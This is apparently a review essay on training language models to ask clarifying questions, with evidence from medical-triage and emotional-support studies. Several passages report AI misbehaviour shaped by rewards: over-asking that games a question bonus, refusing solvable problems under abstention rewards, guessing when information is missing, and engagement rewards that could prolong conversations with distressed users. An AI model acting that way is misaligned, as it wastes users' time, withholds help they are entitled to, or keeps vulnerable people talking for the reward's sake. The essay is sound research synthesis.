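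where a frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities. This mostly improved what the model asked. The bonus changed how often it asked, because it also penalised the model for failing to ask about an ambiguous request.

The first row suggests that looking further ahead may not solve the problem. The rate is probably low because the model asked no questions in the test after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. If an assistant almost never asks, as the arithmetic of preference tuning predicts when the penalty for change is weak, a reward that favours questions may rarely have any to score, so the habit of not asking could persist after its original cause is gone.

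Li and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning used about 1,300 conversations that included clarification, yet it produced no clarifying questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning produced many. Li and colleagues don't explain why theirs had so little effect, and their results come from a single random seed. Neither imitation nor a reward for correct answers can be relied on to teach a model to ask.

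### The failures that a reward invites

CIGAsk's bonus encourages a lot of unnecessary questions. On an ambiguous request, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking, a difference of 0.6. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and nothing for not asking. Asking therefore raises the expected bonus whenever the request has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous. The trained model asked questions on 26.0% of clear requests in PACIFIC, and because clear requests are much more common there than ambiguous ones, they accounted for about 61% of its questions.

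AskBench's reward penalizes early answers more heavily. The model loses 2 points for answering before the last permitted turn, even if the answer is correct. It earns 1 point for a question that covers every missing fact and 0.8 for one that covers some of them, but loses 0.8 for one that covers none. On the last turn, it earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model obtained every missing fact before answering in 67.9% of the cases it answered, up from 21.4%, and its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 56.7% accuracy without special training, although it obtained all the facts in only 12.4% of cases.

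Asking is unlikely to explain the whole increase in accuracy. On medical exam questions with no missing information, the trained model's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. It had practised on medical questions, so it probably learned some medicine or saw material that overlapped with the test. The over-asking is easier to attribute to the reward, which never favours an immediate answer. On a separate set of clearly specified tasks, the model answered directly 62.5% of the time, down from 100% before training. But the scores on this set are all multiples of one eighth, so it may have contained only eight tasks.

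A model trained to ask questions can also get worse at answering. Andukuri and colleagues generated ten conversations for each request, kept the one that made an ideal reply most probable, and fine-tuned the model on the questions in it. When they trained on the questions alone, the model kept asking and its replies got worse. When they also trained on the ideal replies, the model learned to mention personal details that nobody had told it, because GPT-4 had written those replies with full knowledge of the invented user. Pairing the questions with the model's own answers worked, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's replies to the original model's on 72% of requests.

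That figure depends on the replies GPT-4 generated as ideal. Its interview advice for an invented astrophysicist includes a comparison between unexpected interview questions and the mysterious letters she has been receiving. A reward based on such replies gives an assistant credit for finding out about the letters, although they are irrelevant to the interview.

CLARITI's reward avoids some of this by giving more credit for questions about details that matter to the fix. To identify those details, Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured which missing information was most closely associated with an agent's failure to fix a bug, and error messages ranked first. The coding agent solved 22.4% of incomplete bug reports without clarification, 35.6% after GPT-5's questions and 36.8% after CLARITI's. The last two figures differ by three bugs out of 250, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions,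 compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

Whether users could answer the questions mattered just as much. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. Even the full model averaged only 0.373 on answerability, which suggests that well over half of its questions requested information the simulated user couldn't provide or had already given.

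### How penalties shift the balance

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) show in *Abstain-R1* how much depends on the size of a penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems, about 30% of which had no determinable answer, for example because a variable was undefined. The model could answer or write "I don't know" and explain what was missing. This choice between guessing and admitting a gap is similar to the one an assistant faces, though admitting a gap isn't quite the same as asking a question.

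Apart from a point for correct formatting, a right answer to a solvable problem earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. On an unsolvable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3, or 1 if the explanation correctly identified the gap. Refusing to answer a solvable problem cost c. Suppose the model thinks there is a probability u that a problem is unsolvable, and would solve it half the time if it is solvable. Answering earns 0.5 · (1 − u) on average. Refusing with a correct explanation earns u − c · (1 − u). Refusing is therefore better if

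u > (0.5 + c) / (1.5 + c)

The second column of the table gives this threshold, and the other columns show what happened when Liang and colleagues changed c.

| Penalty c | Threshold for refusing | Refuses unsolvable problems | Refuses solvable problems | Solves solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

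With no penalty, the threshold is close to the 30% of training problems that were unsolvable, so even slight signs that a problem is unsolvable make refusing the better choice. Adding a penalty made the model answer more often, as the formula predicts. But when the penalty went from 0.5 to 1, correct refusals rose slightly instead of falling further, so the formula is only a rough guide to what training produces.

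Liang and colleagues also trained a version without any unsolvable problems. It solved more of the solvable ones (67.5%), so a developer who measured only that accuracy would have chosen it. But it refused only 4.4% of the unsolvable ones, less than half the starting model's rate of 9.4%. This experiment supports the idea that training on checkable answers can make a model guess when information is missing.

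### Cooperative users and factual tasks

Almost all of this evidence depends on simulated users who answer relevant questions promptly and truthfully. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are probably an upper limit, because real people give partial answers, change the subject or decline to explain. Results also vary between cooperative simulators. The 72% preference for STaR-GATE's replies fell to 65% when Andukuri and colleagues used a different model as the user, and it never exceeded 62% with a third model. In Ta and colleagues' tests, most or all of the benefit of asking disappeared when users were vague or contradictory.

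CollabLLM is an exception, because Wu and colleagues also tested it with 201 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who wrote documents with help from either CollabLLM or an ordinary assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time. The time saved suggests that the questions were worth answering, at least for writing, but the trained model also made more suggestions, which may explain some of the improvement.

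Most of these methods also require a known right answer. They reward a question for uncovering an item on a hidden list or making a known answer more probable. The message about the lost promotion has no such answer. Asking "What did your manager tell you about the decision?" might help the writer think or feel heard even if the reply doesn't change the assistant's advice, but CIGAsk's measure of information could give that question no value.

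STaR-GATE's requests include one for ways to reduce negative thoughts, but the researchers judged replies by how well they suited an invented person, not by whether anyone felt better. Zhao and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover perceived empathy. None of the methods in the table was designed for conversations with people in distress, so their success with tables and bug reports is weak evidence that they would make an assistant a good listener.

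CollabLLM's reward would be the easiest to apply to such a conversation, because part of it is a judge's rating of engagement, which doesn't require a correct answer. On document writing, that rating rose from 0.46 to 0.92 after training, partly because the model had learned to score well on it. With a lonely or distressed person, the same reward could favour questions that prolong the conversation whether or not they help.

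## Does answering before asking hurt people in medicine and emotional support?

Training can make a model ask more questions, but that is worth doing only if it helps people. Medicine has the best evidence on this, because researchers can compare a person's or a model's conclusions with those of doctors.

### From 94.9% to 34.5%

The most widely cited figures come from a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine that they were ill. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different model, while a control group used whatever they would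 normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. Zhang and colleagues, who built VagueBench, cite this difference as a fall in diagnostic accuracy when symptoms are underspecified. But the lower figure is based on people's final answers, so it also reflects what went wrong after the model replied. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where accuracy was lost.

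| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in 68.6% of conversations. About 26 points of the fall therefore came from conversations where no relevant condition was suggested, and at least 34 points came from participants leaving a relevant suggestion out of their answers. This split is approximate, because participants could also name a condition that the model had not mentioned. The scoring also favours long lists, since one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

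Missing questions can explain only part of the 26 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, with or without a question from the model. In the other nine, a good question might have brought out more. In other conversations, the model misinterpreted the information it had. In one reply, for example, it focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

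Asking questions might also have reduced the errors that came later. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the ones participants picked out were hardly more accurate. With more information, the models might have suggested fewer wrong ones. More information would have improved the choice of care less, because even with the full scenario the models recommended the right level only 56.3% of the time.

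The study used models from 2024, and none was set up to ask before answering, so it can't show what asking would have achieved. It also gives reason to doubt the simulated users in most of the training experiments described earlier. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people found difficult.

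### A randomised test of interviewing first

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) directly compared asking questions with letting the user lead. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The basic version was instructed only to keep to health topics and list possible diagnoses, so the user led the conversation. Two versions asked about the standard points of a medical history, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions, and one of them gave a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn.

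The researchers counted a list as accurate if its first five entries included the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the basic one, with accuracy averaging 27.57% higher. The two that followed a standard medical history reached 77.5% accuracy, and the two that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

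The version that gave provisional diagnoses while it asked questions also clearly beat the basic version. The benefit therefore seems to come from getting the information, which an assistant can do without withholding its answer. The complaint about assistants can thus involve two separate faults that are easy to confuse, answering early and failing to ask at all.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and clinicians reviewed 517 of those cases. If people with little to say were more likely to abandon the interviews, the interviews would have looked better than they were. But the researchers also dropped conversations that were too thin to assess. That probably removed more conversations from the basic version, which would have made it look better too.

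Breda and colleagues scored the accuracy of the model's list of diagnoses. They did not measure what people took from the list, or whether anyone recovered sooner or got more suitable care. Interviewing should make the model more likely to suggest the correct diagnosis, but the experiment did not test whether people then act on the suggestion.

### How often do health assistants ask?

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had people discuss their own health questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had no special instructions, and 90.1% of its first replies contained no question.

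OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark scores replies to realistic health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. One of its themes, context seeking, covers messages that lack important information. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied these criteria to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The overviews earned 35.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness on context-seeking questions, compared with 62.0% on questions about emergency referrals. These scores don't measure how often the overviews asked for more information, and search summaries are poorly suited to conversation. The overviews were also inaccurate or harmful less often on context-seeking questions than on most other themes, so they probably lost points there mainly by leaving things out.

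A short prompt may help. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes one that tells a model to ask focused questions when missing information could change the answer, and to give useful guidance under stated assumptions where it can. All four models tested scored higher with the prompt on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. But the prompt also tells the model to check the request for mistaken premises, so the gains may not come entirely from asking questions.

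OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that, in physicians' judgment, GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to seek needed context than older models did, and less often than other physicians who had unlimited time to write a reply. However, a physician writing a single reply to a stranger may ask fewer questions than they would in a consultation.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) found much more room for improvement. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on cases in which a patient reveals information in stages. At each of 269 points, the model had to communicate one of four next steps. The table shows how often, on average, models chose the right step, first with no prompt and then with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

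| Right next step | No prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary medical appointment | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

When the models should have asked a question, their most common mistake was to recommend an ordinary appointment. This is usually safe, but it can waste the person's time and money. Hua and colleagues point out that it can also end the conversation before the person mentions how long the symptom has lasted.

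The models also asked at the wrong times, which asking more often would not fix by itself. Without the prompt, only about a third of the replies that counted as questions came when a question was the right step. When the right step was an ordinary appointment, the most common mistake was to ask for more information.

The 19.0% figure is probably somewhat too low. Hua and colleagues limited replies to 300 tokens, which may have cut short 14% of the unprompted ones, and any question at the end would be lost first. GPT-5.5 also classified which step each reply communicated, and one of the two human reviewers agreed with its labels on only 85% of a sample.

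### Ratings of emotional support

Emotional support has no diagnosis to check an answer against, so most researchers rely on ratings, and models do well on these. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) collected replies from language models, mental health professionals and untrained people to two examples of online harassment. Another 431 people read an example with replies from GPT-4o and both human groups, and rated GPT-4o's higher for taking the person's perspective, validating emotions and encouraging action. On validation, GPT-4o averaged 5.25, the professionals 4.07 and the untrained people 4.38.

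This result suggests that advice doesn't always feel cold. The models in the study suggested 5.6 ways of coping per reply, compared with 1.3 for people, and readers still felt that GPT-4o understood the situation. But the researchers had asked everyone how they would advise the target of the harassment, so a question would have been an odd response. They also defined encouragement to act as one of three parts of empathic listening, so advice counted toward empathy by definition. The readers were only imagining the harassment, so the researchers couldn't learn whether the advice worked.

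Clinicians saw less difference between models and people. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) asked 54 clinicians to rate replies to invented patients in an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The patients had persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explained better. The clinicians didn't know who had written each reply. They gave Llama 3.1 and human therapists almost the same ratings for helpfulness (3.85 and 3.93 out of 5) and overall quality, and rated the model slightly higher for empathy.

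The clinicians' written comments were more critical. Some found the model's replies generic and at times too empathetic, with advice that did not challenge the patient enough and might reinforce avoidance. They praised the therapists for balancing empathy with concrete suggestions for change. Only 30 of the clinicians wrote comments, and those with a criticism may have been more likely to do so. But they complained that the model pushed patients too little, whereas the therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study mostly thought that chatbots made suggestions too soon. The patients in Lamm and colleagues' study already had a diagnosis and a treatment plan, so there was less to find out before giving advice.

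Ratings also depend on whether people wanted to talk to an AI. In the experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above a person's. The human listeners were other participants, not professionals, so the experiments are weak evidence of how an AI compares with a therapist. But a high average rating for AI support may not apply to someone who wanted a person and could not find one.

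### What an immediate rating can miss

A reply can feel good and still leave someone worse off later. Suppose a patient has been avoiding exercise for fear of worsening their symptoms. A warm message agreeing that the exercise can wait will probably get a high rating that evening, but the exercise may be harder to face the following week. Questions can have a similar effect. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, they left participants more satisfied but less careful.

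Some effects appear only with repeated use. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to an AI for five minutes a day. Participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. This shift could isolate someone who stops calling a friend, though it could help someone who has nobody to talk to. The finding also complicates the case for asking questions, because a good follow-up question tends to make a conversation more personal.

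Immediate ratings still matter, partly because someone who feels dismissed by the first reply may leave before mentioning the most important fact. Relief on a bad evening is also valuable in itself, even if it doesn't last.

None of these studies randomly assigned people with a real problem to versions of the same model that either asked questions first or gave advice first, then followed up weeks later. The claim that early advice harms people who want emotional support therefore rests mostly on therapists' informed judgement, not on measured outcomes.

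### OpenAI's change for personal decisions

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) addresses the complaint directly. It says that when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should not give an answer, but should help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI promised new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions "soon". It also said that an earlier update had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, as well as whether people like an answer in the moment.

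OpenAI put the policy into its October 2025 Model Spec, but there is little evidence about whether ChatGPT's behaviour changed. The August announcement gave no measurements, and OpenAI's 2026 results on seeking context are about health. GPT-5's high score on HumanAgencyBench is weak evidence, because other companies' models of the time also scored high and the test was not about decisions such as a break-up. Researchers could test for a change directly by sending the same messages about relationships to versions of ChatGPT from before and after the policy, and counting how often each asked a question before recommending anything.

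The policy suits someone with ordinary doubts about a relationship, but it fits poorly when the partner is abusive and the user may need to hear that plainly. The opening message may not show which situation the user is in, so there is good reason to ask. But once the answers make abuse clear, further balanced questions could do harm.

### What asking costs

The most serious harm is delay in an emergency. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit or lie down, listed signs that warrant an ambulance, and ended with four questions. The researchers argue that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in such a long reply, and that the model should have asked its questions with only brief precautions.

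They have a point about the length, but some advice should still come before the questions. An assistant should suggest sitting down without waiting for a reply, because doing so is sensible whatever the user says next. It should also tell someone with sudden weakness on one side to call an ambulance before it asks any questions.

Asking more questions would not fix every failure in an emergency. Hua and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies, even though it had a complete description of each case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) adds that in borderline cases its advice became less urgent when family or friends played down the symptoms. The answers to a model's questions can therefore make its advice worse.

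Answering questions also takes effort, though people may mind less than one would expect. In a small study by Sayres and colleagues, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. In a larger one, 130 people found a question-asking assistant more helpful and better tailored to them than ordinary Gemini, but had no clear preference on ease of use or on which they would use next time. The question-asking version also showed its answers in a separate column, which may explain part of the result. We can learn little from these studies about people in distress, since the larger one excluded questions about mental health.

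How an assistant asks questions also affects the burden. When Sayres and colleagues tested a version that gave long answers, only one participant directly answered its questions. Others overlooked them or thought they were rhetorical. The scoring guide in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) penalizes regularly asking several questions at once, and presuming feelings with phrases such as "You must be so worried". *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) penalizes asking an essential question too late to affect the decision. To satisfy both guides, an assistant that asks the dizzy user one question at a time must start with the question most likely to reveal an emergency.

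Finally, questions draw out private facts that people had not planned to share, such as a diagnosis or a partner's behaviour. Participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments expected an AI to be slightly more confidential than a human listener, but the company that runs it may keep a record. OpenAI gave researchers access to conversation data for the 28-day study, and Breda and colleagues plan to share their conversations with other researchers after removing names and other identifying details. These people had joined a study, but the examples show that answers can be kept after a conversation ends. An assistant should therefore ask only for facts that could change its reply; to discuss a lost promotion, for example, it may not need the employer's name.

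### When does asking first matter most?

Asking first matters most when people don't know which facts are relevant. A patient may not realise that the timing of a headache is important, whereas someone who wants a shorter email can usually say what is wrong with it. The value-of-information rule implies that asking also matters when the answer could change the advice and a mistake would be hard to undo, as with stopping a medicine or leaving a partner. It matters even more if the person is unlikely to notice a wrong guess.

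The person who lost a promotion and can't sleep meets some of these conditions. "Keep a fixed bedtime" is harmless advice after one bad night, but it could end the conversation before the person mentions that they have slept badly for two months and stopped seeing friends. "How long has this been going on?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the answer could change the advice completely. If the person also hinted at suicide, the assistant should ask about that first and give a crisis number in the same reply.
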